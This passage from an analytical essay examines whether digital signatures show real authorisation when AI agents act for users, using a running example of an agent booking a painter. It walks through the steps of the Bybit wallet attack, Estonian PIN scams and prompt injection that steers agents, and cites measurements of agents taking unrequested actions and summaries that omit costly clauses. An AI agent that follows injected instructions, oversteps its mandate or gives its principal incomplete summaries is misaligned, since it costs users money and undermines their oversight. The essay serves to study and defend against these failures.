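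Approving every contract isn't necessarily safer, because someone who has to confirm twelve orders a day will soon stop reading them. One mandate that she has thought about may reflect her wishes better than twelve hurried approvals. The better choice depends on how much the contracts allowed by the mandate differ and how easily she can undo a bad one. Tins of the same white paint are interchangeable and Ana can return them, so a mandate for "two tins, €80 in total" is enough. Painters differ in ways that a mandate's fields don't record, so for the painting job Ana would do better to sign a mandate that lets her agent collect quotations and negotiate, and then sign the €2,900 contract herself. Signing it herself takes a few minutes and gives her a chance to ask the painter about the parquet.

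## When does a valid signature stop showing that the person authorised the act?

A valid signature on the painter's contract shows that somebody or something applied Ana's private key to that text. To conclude that she authorised what her agent did, the painter has to assume five more things, any of which can be false even when the signature is valid.

| What has to be true | How it could fail when Ana hires a painter |
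|---|---|
| Ana used the key | Her agent entered a PIN that it had stored |
| The screen showed what she signed | The screen showed a contract at €2,900, but the card signed one at €3,400 |
| She understood it | She missed a clause about three years of maintenance |
| She could have refused | It was the fortieth request that day, and she approved it by reflex |
| What happened is what she signed | The agent paid the deposit into a stranger's account |

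The list combines requirements that standards and courts mostly treat separately. Much of the evidence comes from bank fraud and cryptocurrency theft, where the losses are large enough that someone finds out which assumption failed.

### A signature without the signatory

Criminals often don't need a copy of the victim's key. Estonians can log in and sign with Smart-ID, a phone app that has a PIN1 and a PIN2 like the Estonian card. In January 2026, the country's Information System Authority (RIA) knew of no case in which somebody had copied key components from a person's phone and reused them on another device. But its *Confirmation Letter* (2026) also warns that incidents and losses connected to Smart-ID had recently increased.

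A fraudster can get around a person's key by creating another in the same name. RIA's *A surge in scams costs Estonian people 29 million euros* describes how callers posing as staff of the Estonian Health Insurance Fund got enough information from the chief financial officer of Hekotek, a machinery manufacturer, to open a new Smart-ID account in the officer's name. After more calls, they gained access to the officer's computer through remote-desktop software, opened the banking application and approved payments with the new account. They made 52 transfers totalling €1.6 million in two hours, and the company permanently lost more than €1 million. Hekotek and its former finance chief are now in court over who has to bear the loss.

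The bank received 52 approvals from an identity in the officer's name, but the officer had never controlled that identity's key. Even perfect care with the original PINs would not have prevented those approvals.

A company's keys have a similar weakness, because software usually requests the signatures. In late October 2026, thieves took about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. According to Syed, Khan and Akrama (2026), in *Intent-Bound Authorization for Cryptocurrency Withdrawals Under Backend Compromise*, Binance's preliminary account found no evidence that private keys had leaked. Constantin (2026), in *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack*, reports that the attackers used a fake job interview, a tampered developer tool and an internal AI tool. The full technical story isn't settled, but Syed and colleagues explain that an attacker who controls a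 service allowed to request signatures can obtain genuine ones without having the key.

An AI agent that has Ana's PIN is a service of this kind. Anyone who gains control of the agent can get her signature without extracting the key from the chip.

### What you see is what you sign

Suppose Ana enters the PIN herself. The principle "what you see is what you sign" requires that a signer can read, in full, exactly what the key is about to sign. An identity card can't guarantee this, because a malicious program could show Ana a harmless letter while sending the card the hash of a loan agreement.

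Ellison and Schneier, like McCullagh and Caelli, were worried about untrustworthy computers in 2000. In 2025, attackers used a similar method on Bybit, another cryptocurrency exchange.

Bybit kept some of its funds in a "cold" wallet, meaning one whose keys stay offline. At least three people had to approve each transfer out of it. They used a website called Safe{Wallet}, which collects the approvals, together with small signing devices that hold the keys. On 21 February 2025, they approved what looked like a routine transfer to another of Bybit's own wallets. Rivas, Santos and Sanz (2025), in *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack*, reconstruct the attack from the malicious code, which was publicly accessible:

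1. The attackers compromised the computer of a Safe{Wallet} developer and added a few lines to the website's code.
2. The website worked normally until one of Bybit's signers was about to approve a transaction from the cold wallet.
3. The added code saved a copy of the real transaction, put a different one in its place and sent that to the signer's device.
4. Once the signer had approved, the code attached the new signature to the original details, so the next signer's screen probably showed the expected transfer again.

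The signers had in fact approved an instruction to run a program that the attackers had written. It was labelled "transfer" and moved zero tokens, but it changed the entry that determines which software controls the wallet. This gave control to the attackers' own software, and they emptied the wallet. Rivas and colleagues put the loss at more than $1.4 billion, including 401,347 units of the currency ether, and the FBI put it at about $1.5 billion (*North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack*, 2025). Matthews (2026) reports in *World’s biggest crypto exchange hit by record $6.3 billion hack* that it was the largest cryptocurrency theft on record until one at Binance that was about four times as large.

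The signatures were valid, and requiring three of them helped little because every signer relied on the same website. *Bridging the Cybersecurity Gap Between Web2 and Web3* (2026) lists the lack of an independent check on the transaction before approval among the weaknesses behind the theft.

The signing devices had their own screens. Bybit's chief executive, Ben Zhou, was the last to sign. According to CertiK's *Bybit Incident Technical Analysis*, he said on a livestream two hours later that the website had shown the correct address and that he hadn't checked the data on his device.

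Checking the transaction before signing might not have helped the signer. Rivas and colleagues compared how the real and false transactions would have looked on common wallet screens. Both consisted largely of long strings of letters and digits. The most important difference was that the false one had a 1 instead of a 0 in the field for the type of operation, and Bybit had made a legitimate transaction with a 1 there the month before.

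### A summary that leaves something out

Ana could end up in the same position without any attacker. Her agent finds a painter and sends her a summary that lists two rooms, a price of €2,900 and a start on Monday. She approves it and enters her PIN. The contract also contains a three-year maintenance plan at €30 a month, which the summary doesn't mention. The plan adds €1,080, so she has committed herself to €3,980, almost €1,000 more than her limit.

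All the technical checks pass. Even if she signed remotely, with her approval tied to a single document, that document was this exact contract, including the maintenance plan.

If the signing window contained only the agent's summary and an "approve" button, it didn't show Ana what she signed. If it opened the full contract and she scrolled to the end, it showed her the terms and she just didn't read them. The painter can't tell which happened. Ana's best evidence would be a stored copy of the summary, which the operator may not have kept.

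An agent may make this omission even when it is working correctly, since a summary has to leave something out. If told to find a painter for at most €3,000, it might well treat the price of the job as the important figure and the maintenance plan as a minor detail.

### Entering the wrong PIN

People can also misunderstand what kind of act they are performing. Estonia's separate codes for logging in and signing should be good at preventing this, but they help only if the holder remembers the difference when someone is trying to confuse her.

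The clearest example is a fraud described in *E-services suffer worst breach yet*, an older report in the Estonian newspaper Postimees. Victims received a text message that seemed to come from their bank and asked them to update their details. The link led to a copy of the bank's website, which asked them to log in with Mobile-ID, a phone-based identity with two PINs. The fraudsters obtained both PINs and used them at that same moment to open Smart-ID accounts in the victims' names. The victims thought they were logging in, but their PINs authorised the creation of a new identity that somebody else controlled.

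RIA describes a 2025 case in which a caller posing as an electrician arranged an appointment with a non-profit organisation that was expecting an electrician, and asked the person who answered to confirm it with PIN1. Callers posing as a police officer and a bank employee then said that somebody had broken into the organisation's account and made several payments. They had the victim enter PIN1 and PIN2 repeatedly, supposedly to reverse the payments. Each use of PIN2 apparently approved a new payment instead, and the organisation lost more than €120,000.

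It's hard to say how common this is. The Estonian Banking Association's *Prevention of fraud* counts 3,685 fraud victims in 2025, with losses of nearly €31 million, including about €11.5 million from scam calls. RIA's total for the year is €29 million, three times the figure for 2024. ERR News' *Bank fraud on the rise in Estonia* (2025) reports that bank fraud took €6.1 million in the first eight months of 2025, compared with €2.3 million in all of 2024. These figures don't show how many victims mistook a signature for a login, and many lost money in other ways, for example on fake investments. The cases do show that separate PINs don't reliably stop people from confusing logging in with signing.

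### Would plain language help?

An experiment with cryptocurrency wallets suggests that a better screen can prevent many mistakes of this kind. Qin and Duan (2026), in *What I Sign Is Not What I See*, asked 128 people who had used such wallets to sign or reject six simulated requests each. Half the participants saw an ordinary wallet screen. The other half saw the same screen with a coloured risk rating and a sentence explaining what the signature would do.

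| Request | Signed on the ordinary screen | Signed with the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Logging in to a marketplace (low risk) | 61.5% | 86.3% |
| Swapping one currency for another (medium risk) | 73.1% | 51.0% |
| Giving a program unlimited access to one's funds (high risk) | 36.5% | 9.8% |
| A phishing request (high risk) | 32.7% | 17.7% |

People signed the harmless login more often with the explanation than without it, so it didn't just frighten them. But it made some of them avoid the currency swap, and more than one in six still signed the phishing request.

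No real money was at stake, and some participants seem to be missing from the results, because the percentages fit groups of 52 and 51 people rather than the two groups of 64 that Qin and Duan describe. Still, the drop from 36.5% to 9.8% is large, and the missing participants probably don't explain all of it.

In a preliminary survey of 50 wallet users, 78% said they checked the amount and 71% the recipient's address, but few looked at the expiry time. Such users would likely miss a detail like a three-year maintenance term.

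The explanations in the experiment came from software that had no stake in the answer, whereas Ana's comes from the agent that chose the painter. If the agent overlooked the maintenance plan when it compared quotations, it will probably overlook it again in the summary. One participant said a wrong explanation would be "worse than no explanation". That may be true for Ana, because without a summary she might have opened the contract.

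### The fiftieth request

A signature is poor evidence of a decision if the signer had no real chance to say no. Sometimes pressure takes away that chance. The person at the Estonian non-profit could have hung up, but believed that the organisation's money was disappearing and that only the PINs would stop it. With AI agents, the more common cause is the number of requests.

The best figures concern Claude Code, an agent for programmers made by the AI company Anthropic. By default, it used to ask its user for permission before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls the result "approval fatigue", meaning that people stop paying close attention to what they approve. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of these requests.

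That figure alone doesn't show that users are inattentive, because a perfectly attentive user would also approve 97% of commands if 97% were harmless. Anthropic therefore also ran an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers worked on a coding task in a test environment. Partway through, one permission request was changed to show a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests.

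Even fresh testers missed five out of six, so habit explains only part of the problem. The testers also had less to lose than people working on their own projects, which may have made them careless. The comparison between early and late requests may exaggerate the effect of fatigue if the people who reached 50 requests had been clicking fastest from the start.

Anthropic had a commercial interest in the result, because it published the study to support replacing most of these requests with an automatic check called auto mode. In auto mode, a separate program reviews each action and blocks those it classifies as risky. It blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands. Anthropic made auto mode the default for many Claude Code users in August 2026 and announced in October that most of its other Claude apps would follow.

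By June 2026, many users had stopped approving every command themselves. About half of the active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let certain commands run without a permission request, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off.

Signing a contract is more serious than letting a program run a command in a test environment, and people may well look harder at a window that asks for their signing PIN. But if Ana's agent asks her to approve every quotation, message and deposit, the contract will arrive among many requests that were all fine. An automatic check would probably protect her better than her fortieth approval. But then no person would have decided on most of what the agent does, and the record would show that a program found no problem with the act, not that Ana wanted it.

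### After the signature

Ana may read the whole contract, understand it and sign it willingly, and her agent may then do something she didn't agree to. The signature protects the text from changes but doesn't control what the agent does next. The agent might ask the painter to do the hallway as well, for another €400, or pay the €500 deposit to an account number from an e-mail that the painter never sent.

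Human employees make the second mistake too. In November 2025, an Estonian company received an invoice that seemed to come from a long-standing supplier and gave new bank details. The supplier had changed its account before, so nobody was suspicious, and the company sent about €50,000 to fraudsters, according to RIA. Any signed contract between the company and its supplier would still have been valid, but it would not have prevented the fraud.

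Software can also check that an action is permitted and then act after the situation has changed. Engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026), a survey of 39 papers, gives an example from Claude Code. When users opened an untrusted folder, older versions could run code from it before they had answered whether they trusted it, so a user could genuinely approve something that had already happened. Anthropic has fixed the flaw.

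Permissions can also last longer than they are needed. If Ana lets the agent into her e-mail to fetch a quotation, it may still have access after the painter has left. One design in Rashidi's survey withdraws each permission as soon as the agent finishes the subtask that required it.

Agents also do things nobody asked for. Rashidi cites a measurement in which agents took harmless but unrequested actions at rates of up to 17.1% under realistic instructions, and found that none of the surveyed papers on access control addressed this. An agent trying to be helpful could also do something expensive, such as adding the hallway because the painter offered a discount.

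### Valid credentials, someone else's goal

An agent has to read things that strangers wrote, such as web pages, e-mails and quotations. Strangers may put new instructions for the agent in that text, which is called prompt injection. An agent that follows those instructions is no longer working for its principal.

None of the credentials described so far would reveal it. The agent logs in with its own valid certificate, which correctly names Ana as its principal. If it has a mandate for one painter at up to €3,000, the mandate is genuine and a booking at €2,900 is within the limit. Only the agent's reason for choosing this painter has changed, and no certificate records that reason.

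Anthropic hired a testing company, Trajectory Labs, to measure how often such attacks succeed. It ran 72 scenarios ten times each against several programming agents. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against three of Anthropic's models in auto mode. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 5.83% succeeded with OpenAI's automatic review on, and 19.03% with full access and no review. The comparison between the two companies comes from a test Anthropic paid for, and it may already be out of date because OpenAI released a new version of its review system before Anthropic published the results. The safeguards around a model make a large difference, which is more useful for Ana to know than how the companies compare. Zero successes in 720 attempts is a good result, but it doesn't rule out attacks the testers hadn't thought of, and an agent looking for a painter reads pages from many people who want to be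 chosen.

Keeping the signing key away from the agent gives some protection, because a misled agent can't then complete a signature by itself. But it can still pick the contract, write the summary and tell Ana that everything is in order. She then uses her own key, freely and in good faith, to sign what the stranger who misled the agent wanted signed.

### Approval codes for an amount and a payee

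EU payment rules partly solve this problem with dynamic linking. According to Syed and colleagues, the code that approves a payment must be specific to the amount and the payee, and must stop working if either changes. When Ana pays the €500 deposit, her phone shows the amount and the payee before she approves. If the agent then changes the amount to €800, the approval is no longer valid.

This resembles remote signing at the higher level of sole control, where her approval works for only one document, but she can read "€500" and a name more easily than a hash. The code covers only the amount and the name, so it would not have caught the maintenance plan, where €2,900 and the painter's name were both correct. It also wouldn't have protected the Estonian company with the false invoice if the staff approved the new account believing it was their supplier's.

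Syed and colleagues propose a stricter version for cryptocurrency exchanges. A withdrawal would go roughly like this:

1. The customer confirms the recipient, amount, currency and network to a service that is separate from the exchange's ordinary systems. A login or a general security prompt isn't enough, because it doesn't contain these details.
2. The ordinary systems prepare the transaction.
3. An independent checker works out what the transaction would actually do and compares this with the customer's confirmation. If it finds any effect that it can't interpret, it stops.
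4. A ledger marks the confirmation as used and charges the amount to a spending limit.
5. The signers check all this again before they sign.

In a test on artificial data, a simplified version rejected all 1,200 improper requests and accepted all 3,000 proper ones. When the service that confirms the customer's wishes was deliberately compromised, malicious requests got through, but the spending limit still capped the loss. The test didn't include real transactions or real customers.

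The idea most relevant to Ana is that an approval for a payment can't also be used to change who controls the wallet. Under that rule, the false transaction at Bybit would have needed a separate and stricter approval, even though the amount was zero. A signing app could similarly ask separately about anything in a contract that recurs, renews itself or outlasts the job. It would then ask a separate question about the maintenance plan, showing that it costs €30 a month for three years.

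The third step is the difficult one. Software can work out the effects of a payment from its few fixed fields, but a painter's contract is written in prose. The painter would have to supply the total cost and duration as data alongside the text, or another program would have to extract them and could make the same mistake as the agent.

### A screen the agent can't reach

Another remedy is to show the contract on a device that the agent doesn't control. *Towards Secure Decentralized Applications and Consensus Protocols in Blockchains* (2025) makes this argument for blockchain wallets. If the signing software runs on a compromised computer, or on a device without a screen, an attacker can show the user one transaction and have her sign another. A signing device with its own display lets her compare the two before she confirms.

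Bybit's signers had such devices, so the display has to be readable as well as trustworthy. It also has to be complete. *SmartOTPs* (2018) reports that two popular models showed only the first 24 and 35 bytes of the data their owners were signing, which is too little to show the first line of a painter's contract.

A phone can show the whole contract, but Ana would still have to read it. She is more likely to notice the maintenance plan if the phone highlights the total cost and duration, and if the highlighting software comes from someone other than the agent's operator. She might have to let that software read the contract, which would somewhat reduce her privacy.

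Estonia has changed its phone-based login for a related reason. Until this year, a fraudster could start a login with the victim's identity number and then persuade the victim to type the PIN. In February 2026, the state's login service switched to Smart-ID+, which requires the user to scan a constantly changing QR code on the computer's screen or open the app directly from the service on the phone, according to RIA's *Smart-ID+ introduced on 26 February for more secure login to state e-services* (2026). SK ID Solutions, the app's provider, says in *Estonia’s Government Adopts Smart-ID+ to Strengthen Security* (2026) that entering a PIN is no longer enough to complete a transaction with this version.

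This should stop many of the phone scams, because a caller can't easily get a fresh code in front of the victim's camera. It helps less against a confused or misled agent, because the protection depends on the action starting on the user's own device, where Ana's agent may be running.

### Fewer decisions, and more time

If people stop reading after 50 requests, it makes sense to ask them less often and about more important things. Anthropic's data gives this some support. When Claude Code presents a plan for a whole task, users reject it 39% of the time, compared with 3% for single commands. They may often reject a plan because they prefer another approach, not because they have spotted a danger. The higher rate therefore suggests that people engage with plans, which gives them a chance of catching bad ones, but it doesn't show how often they do.

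Ana's agent could collect quotations without asking her anything, then ask her once to approve a specific painter, contract and price (€3,980 over three years). That is better than asking for twelve small approvals, provided the agent presents the right facts. If it doesn't, she has fewer chances to notice.

Delay is useful for acts that nobody can undo. The thieves at Hekotek made their 52 transfers in only two hours. If the bank had held payments to new recipients overnight, somebody at the company might have noticed them in time. The bank would have had to notify someone other than the finance chief, because the fraudsters already had access to his or her computer. Ana's signing app could likewise hold a contract until the next morning and notify her through a channel where the agent can't read or delete messages. A painter might reasonably object that he can't plan his week around contracts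 that may be cancelled overnight, so it would be better to delay only large or long commitments.

But a delay doesn't ensure that anyone reads the contract. If the notification repeats the agent's summary, Ana will see the same wrong figure the next day and approve it again.

### People have always signed without reading

Hardly anyone reads a contract to the end, but courts have usually held people to their signatures anyway, as they did with the widow whose glasses were broken. So it may seem odd to worry about whether Ana understood what she signed. Postimees' *Taking responsibility ensures the security of electronic identity* similarly compares PINs to door keys, which the holder is responsible for keeping safe, however good the lock is.

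This reply is mostly right about the maintenance plan. Ana could have opened the contract but chose to rely on a summary from her own software. The painter did nothing wrong if the clause was in plain view. A court would probably hold Ana to the clause unless consumer law protected her from it, and I see no strong reason to treat an AI summary as a better excuse than not reading the contract at all.

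But that rule determines who bears the loss. It binds the signer because she had the chance to read the clauses, so it doesn't establish that she really agreed to each one. When an agent enters a stored PIN while Ana is asleep, no person has that chance. If Ana is still bound, the reason is that she handed over the PIN, and her signature adds no evidence of what she wanted.

The number of documents also matters. Someone who signs a few contracts a year can fairly be expected to read them, but an agent may give her that many to sign in an afternoon. Her choice to use the agent and the time it saves her are fair reasons to make her pay for its mistakes, but they don't show that she authorised each act.

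Agents also remove a safeguard that paper transactions provided incidentally. If Ana had hired the painter through an assistant, read the contract herself and paid through her bank, the assistant, Ana and someone at the bank would each have seen part of the deal, and one of them might have noticed a mistake. An agent may find the painter, write the summary, open the signing window and pay the deposit. If it has misread the contract or followed a stranger's instructions, the summary, her approval and the payment will still match, but this proves very little because all three depend on the same agent.

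Finally, painters will learn how agents read, and a painter who knows that his customers see only summaries can put the maintenance plan where a summary is likely to miss it. Unlike with ordinary small print, he would know that the person signing had almost certainly not seen the clause, which makes it harder for him to claim that he relied on her signature in good faith. An honest painter can avoid the problem by sending the total cost and duration to Ana herself before she signs.

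## Can certificates lead from a harmful act to someone who answers for it?

Certificates can lead from an agent's act to a named person if everyone along the way kept the right records, but they can't establish whether that person should pay. Suppose Ana's agent has its own login certificate and a mandate to spend at most €3,000. The painter receives an acceptance at €3,400 through the booking site. He turns down another job, Ana refuses to pay, and he wants to know who will cover his loss.

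### From the booking site back to Ana

The painter has to work backwards, and at each step he depends on a record that somebody else made.

| Step | What the record must contain | What needs checking | Who could falsify it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Booking site | The exact message, its time and the agent's certificate | Whether the certificate was valid at 15.12 | The site |
| Agent's certificate | Who applied for it, and for which key | Whether the applicant really ran the agent | The issuer |
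| Operator | Which copy of the agent held the key, its instructions and what it read | Whether that copy was working for Ana | The operator |
| Mandate | The limits, with Ana's signature | Whether she had withdrawn it by 15.12 | Anyone who could use her key |
| Ana | The identity check behind her own certificate | Whether that certificate was valid when she signed | The issuer, or someone posing as Ana |

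The agent's login signature doesn't cover the messages it sends afterwards, so the site could change €2,900 to €3,400 in its database and the login would still verify. For evidence that doesn't depend on the site, the agent has to sign the message itself, including the price, and the site has to keep that signature.

*An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026) proposes that each party keep its own record. Like the two certificate drafts described earlier, it is an individual Internet-Draft. The user's software records her instructions and approvals. The agent records what it did and what it delegated. The booking site records each request as it arrived, not as the agent described it. A shared trace number links the records. If the site's record shows €3,400 and the agent's shows €2,900, the painter at least knows to investigate what happened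 between the agent and the site.

Another type of record covers changes to the agent's permissions, such as a new approval, a narrower limit or a withdrawal. In chronological order, these records show which permissions the agent had at any given moment.

### Logs that their owners can't rewrite

An operator that keeps the only log can also edit it. A common defence is a hash chain, in which each record contains the hash of the one before. If the operator changes Thursday's price, the hash of that record no longer matches the one stored in the next record. But the operator can quickly recalculate all the later hashes, so the chain protects the painter only if somebody else holds at least one recent hash.

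In *Governing Dynamic Capabilities*, Ziling Zhou (2026) has both the sender and the receiver sign each record, so that neither can change it alone. This method still requires trusting the company that keeps the records not to leave any out.

Kühlewind and Birkholz use a transparency log, a register that allows records to be added but not removed. The log returns a receipt for each record, and the operator then can't deny that the record existed or change what it contained. A false record gets a receipt too, so their draft adds attestation, which is evidence about what software was running, and in what configuration, when it made the record. They acknowledge that the scheme still fails if a service refuses to record what happened or if all the operators collude.

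### Cancelling the certificate in time

Suppose Ana cancels her agent's certificate at 15.05, seven minutes before the acceptance. The booking site last downloaded the issuer's list of revoked certificates at 14.30, so it finds nothing wrong. If it had asked the issuer directly at 15.12, it would have turned the agent away. Whether Ana bears the consequences may depend on how old a list the site could reasonably use. That question can be settled later only if the site kept the list and recorded when it downloaded it.

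The recorded times also need protection, because a site that sets its own clock could falsely date the acceptance 15.04. An independent time-stamping service makes this harder by signing the hash of the message together with the current time. Under eIDAS, courts presume that the time on a qualified time stamp is accurate. The time stamp matters even more if a thief has the agent's key, because without one the thief can put any date on a signature, and years later nobody can tell whether it was made before or after the cancellation.

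Ana also has to cancel more than the mandate. If she withdraws only that, the agent can still log in and click "accept" at a site that doesn't check mandates. If the agent has passed part of the job to other agents, their credentials have to stop working too.

Short-lived certificates limit the damage when these checks fail. Wei's last at most 24 hours, but an agent that can book a painter in a minute can still do a lot in that time. Cancellation also doesn't undo what the agent agreed to before 15.05.

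### Stolen keys, shared accounts and home-made agents

If a thief copied the agent's key, the trail leads to Ana, the wrong person, because all the signatures check out and the certificate correctly links the key to her. The best sign of the theft may be that the operator's log has no acceptance at 15.12. That helps Ana only if the painter believes the operator, which would have an obvious reason to delete an entry showing that its software ignored a limit.

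An act done through a shared account can be traced only to the account. If Ana, her partner and two agents all use one login at the booking site, the site's records can't show which of them accepted. They also can't show whether Ana or an agent acted in her browser session, because the site receives only the cookie that keeps her logged in. In a comment on the plans for an audit standard, the engineer Kieran Sweeney asked for guidance on how to link the steps of a delegation chain when some of them use cookies, API keys (long passwords for programs) or a service's own session tokens. Many agents get access in these ways today, so a standard that covered only the newer tokens would miss much of what they do.

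Somebody who runs an open-weight model on a rented server may have no agent certificate. Ordinary detective work might still find the person through the server company and the payment. For the painter, the practical solution is probably to take a deposit, which he can keep without knowing who paid it.

### When agents hire other agents

Ana's agent may also pass part of the job to other agents. Suppose it asks a search agent to find painters, and the search agent asks a bargaining agent to agree a price. Along the way, the €3,000 limit becomes €3,400. Kühlewind and Birkholz describe a similar case, in which a traveller asks for a cheap flight. The traveller's agent contacts a booking agency's agent, which contacts the airline's agent, and the traveller ends up with a business-class ticket that can't be cancelled. Without linked records, the traveller can't tell which of the three agents went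 wrong, or whom to ask for a refund.

If each agent signs the instruction it passes on and includes the hash of the one it received, an investigator who checks the whole chain can find the step at which the number changed. In the system described in *Attacks and Defenses in Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems with Hop-by-Hop Task Decomposition* (2026), an agent can verify either the last signature or all of them. Verifying only the last takes less work, but it detects tampering only by the agent that sent the message, whereas verifying all of them detects tampering at any step.

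Even a chain of valid signatures can contain the wrong limit, because the search agent may have written "€3,400" by mistake and then signed it. So the recipient must also compare the limits and reject any increase. According to the Internet-Draft *Cross-Org Agent Delegation* (2026), each step should only narrow the authority it received, but often only the issuer's own policy enforces this, and an outsider can't verify it. When the agents belong to different organisations, the booking site may also have to judge a permission that rests on a root certificate it has no agreement to trust.

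Wei's solution is to keep chains short. By default, only the principal may delegate. The draft allows one more step, from the agent to a sub-agent, but advises against going further. Each extra level gives attackers more targets and makes it less clear what legal status the agents in the middle have and whom the log should name as the actor.

That limit may be less restrictive than the flight example suggests, because the airline's agent acts for the airline and needs no authority from Ana. A delegation chain should contain only the agents that act for Ana, though explaining what happened to her booking may require records from many more agents.

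#### One agent that nobody can verify

Rashidi's survey of execution-security research summarises a formal result by Zhou about such chains. The result relies on a test called replay, in which an auditor reruns an agent's declared model on the recorded input and compares the output with what the agent sent.

Suppose five agents work for Ana one after another, and the auditor can't replay the second. Replaying the third shows that it handled the second agent's message as its declared model would, but that message may have come from a person or from a model other than the one declared for the second agent. The fourth and fifth agents' work also depends on that message, so nobody can verify that the output of any agent after the second traces back to Ana, even though each of those agents passes its own test.

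Zhou points out that a signature shows who sent a message, not how the sender computed it. The theorem concerns only the computation, so the painter can still find out which agent sent each message. Another result in the same work matters more to him, because it shows that if nobody recorded the hand-over from the second agent to the third, no auditor can trace the later acts back to Ana.

Replay also works far better for some models than for others. Zhou tested nine and measured the share of characters that came out the same, which was 98.7% for Anthropic's Haiku 4.5 but 16.9% for Kimi K2.5. Even passing many tests gives only statistical assurance. If an operator secretly uses a model that behaves differently on a share *p* of requests, that model passes *n* independent tests with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Since 0.97¹⁰⁰ is about 0.05, 100 passes show with 95% confidence that *p* is at most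 about 3%, and the painter's acceptance could be among that 3%.

One of Zhou's remedies is to have a person check the output of any agent that nobody can verify. If Ana reads and signs the final contract herself, how her agents arrived at it matters much less to the painter.

Responsibility might still pass along a chain whose computations nobody can verify. In *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026), an agent that hands work to a subcontractor has to check the result and remains accountable for all of it, as a builder answers to the customer for the plumber's mistakes. Each agent also passes back the proofs it received from its own subcontractors. The rule is sensible if every agent has a solvent operator bound by a contract, because an agent owns nothing and can't compensate anyone itself.

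### The discussion at IETF 127

Engineers are still debating what a standard audit trail should cover. In May 2026, *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)* (Kühlewind, 2026) requested an IETF session on the problem. The IETF declined in July, but its 127th meeting, in San Francisco in November, included an AUDIT "Birds of a Feather" session, an exploratory discussion held before any working group exists.

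The IETF's agenda excluded presentations of solutions and set aside half an hour for an open discussion of the scope and charter. Kühlewind was to explain the difference between logging and auditing. Other speakers had five minutes each to describe the needs of ordinary users, companies that set up cloud services, and anyone who has to audit spoken or written conversations.

*What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* (Flanagan, 2026) reports that, at the same meeting, a joint session of the groups on OAuth and on software identity considered whether an identifier refers to a piece of software or to one running copy of it. If an operator runs a thousand copies under one identifier, the painter can find the operator, but only the operator's internal records can show which copy accepted €3,400 and for whom.

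Flanagan considers liability perhaps the most compelling reason to identify agents, but not the only one. A service may also want to block malicious requests, or to offer agents a simpler way to place orders. These purposes require different information, and some may not require identifying the agent.

### Is Ana the right person to pay?

Most of these trails lead to someone like Ana by design. Wei's draft, for example, assigns accountability to the natural person at the top of the chain. The painter can then identify Ana, but the mistake may not be Ana's. She may have written "around €3,000", but it is also possible that the operator's software dropped the limit or the model misread it.

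The contract rules described earlier mostly place responsibility first on the user, who sets the task and benefits from it. If Ana has to pay for her agent's mistakes, she also has a reason to set sensible limits on what it can do.

But the operator usually has more control. It can enforce the €3,000 limit in ordinary code outside the model, it sees the same error across many customers, and it can buy insurance and spread the cost. The possible scale of errors strengthens the case for holding the operator responsible. Vahtras, in *Before we power businesses with AI agents*, compares a person who sends an invoice to the wrong customer with an agent that sends it to thousands. An operator is much more likely than any one user to notice an error on that scale. If Ana runs the agent herself, though, she is also the operator.

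The developer, the company that built the model, may be the only one able to correct a fault in the model itself. The developer has less influence if it has published the model for anyone to download and adapt.

Good identifiers could help decide between them. In *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), Alan Chan and colleagues propose giving an identifier to each instance of an AI system, such as a single chat session. They compare these to aircraft identifiers, which pick out one Boeing 747 and also lead to information about others of the same type. If an operator's agents ignored the limits set by 500 customers in one week, Ana's wording was probably not at fault. A trail that records only her name would hide that pattern, so the certificate or the log should also identify the software version.

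*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan et al., 2025) says that shared systems for agents should serve three functions: attribution, shaping how agents interact, and detecting and remedying harm. For Ana and the painter, a quick way to reverse the booking might be more useful than a perfect record of who made it.

#### What the Product Liability Directive covers

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive applies from 9 December 2026 and treats software, including AI, as a product. Even a careful manufacturer is liable for harm from a defective product. The manufacturer could be the operator, the developer of the model, or both.

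Under the directive, private individuals can claim for injury, damage to property and the loss of data that they don't use professionally. Ana may have a claim if her agent deletes her family photographs while tidying up the quotations. She has no claim if it commits her to paying €400 too much, because the directive excludes purely financial loss. The painter can't claim under it for the job he turned down either.

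The directive does make some claims easier to prove. A court can order a company to disclose evidence. It may also presume that a product is defective if the claimant shows that a defect is likely but technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. An agent's logs could be important evidence in such a case. But most disputes about bookings and purchases involve only money, so contract terms and national law will still decide them.

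#### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish describes how blame for an automated system's failure can fall on a person who had little control over it. She compares this person, the one nearest to the machine, to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The person absorbs the blame and so protects the system. One of her cases is the crash of Air France flight 447 in 2009. Ice blocked the aircraft's speed sensors and the autopilot switched itself off, which left the pilots suddenly flying by hand in confusing conditions. The pilots made mistakes, but the design had also failed, because it had given them little practice at flying by hand in such conditions.

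Ana's signature could leave her taking the blame for decisions she had little control over. An operator that asks her to approve everything can later produce a log showing that she approved the €3,400 contract, even if it was the fortieth request that day and the summary left out the price. A more secure signature makes it harder for her to argue that someone else is responsible.

This is a reason to record more than the signature. If the log also contains the screen Ana saw, the instruction she gave and the checks the operator ran, the records that identify her can also show that the operator's software misled her. Kühlewind and Birkholz's records of prompts, replies and approvals could serve this purpose, as long as the operator can't choose which to keep.

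Still, the crumple-zone argument shouldn't leave the painter unpaid, since he can't see what passed between Ana and her operator. It might be fairer for Ana to answer to him where contract law binds her, and for the operator to reimburse her if its software ignored her limit. She would also need a right to see the operator's logs.

### A register of agents

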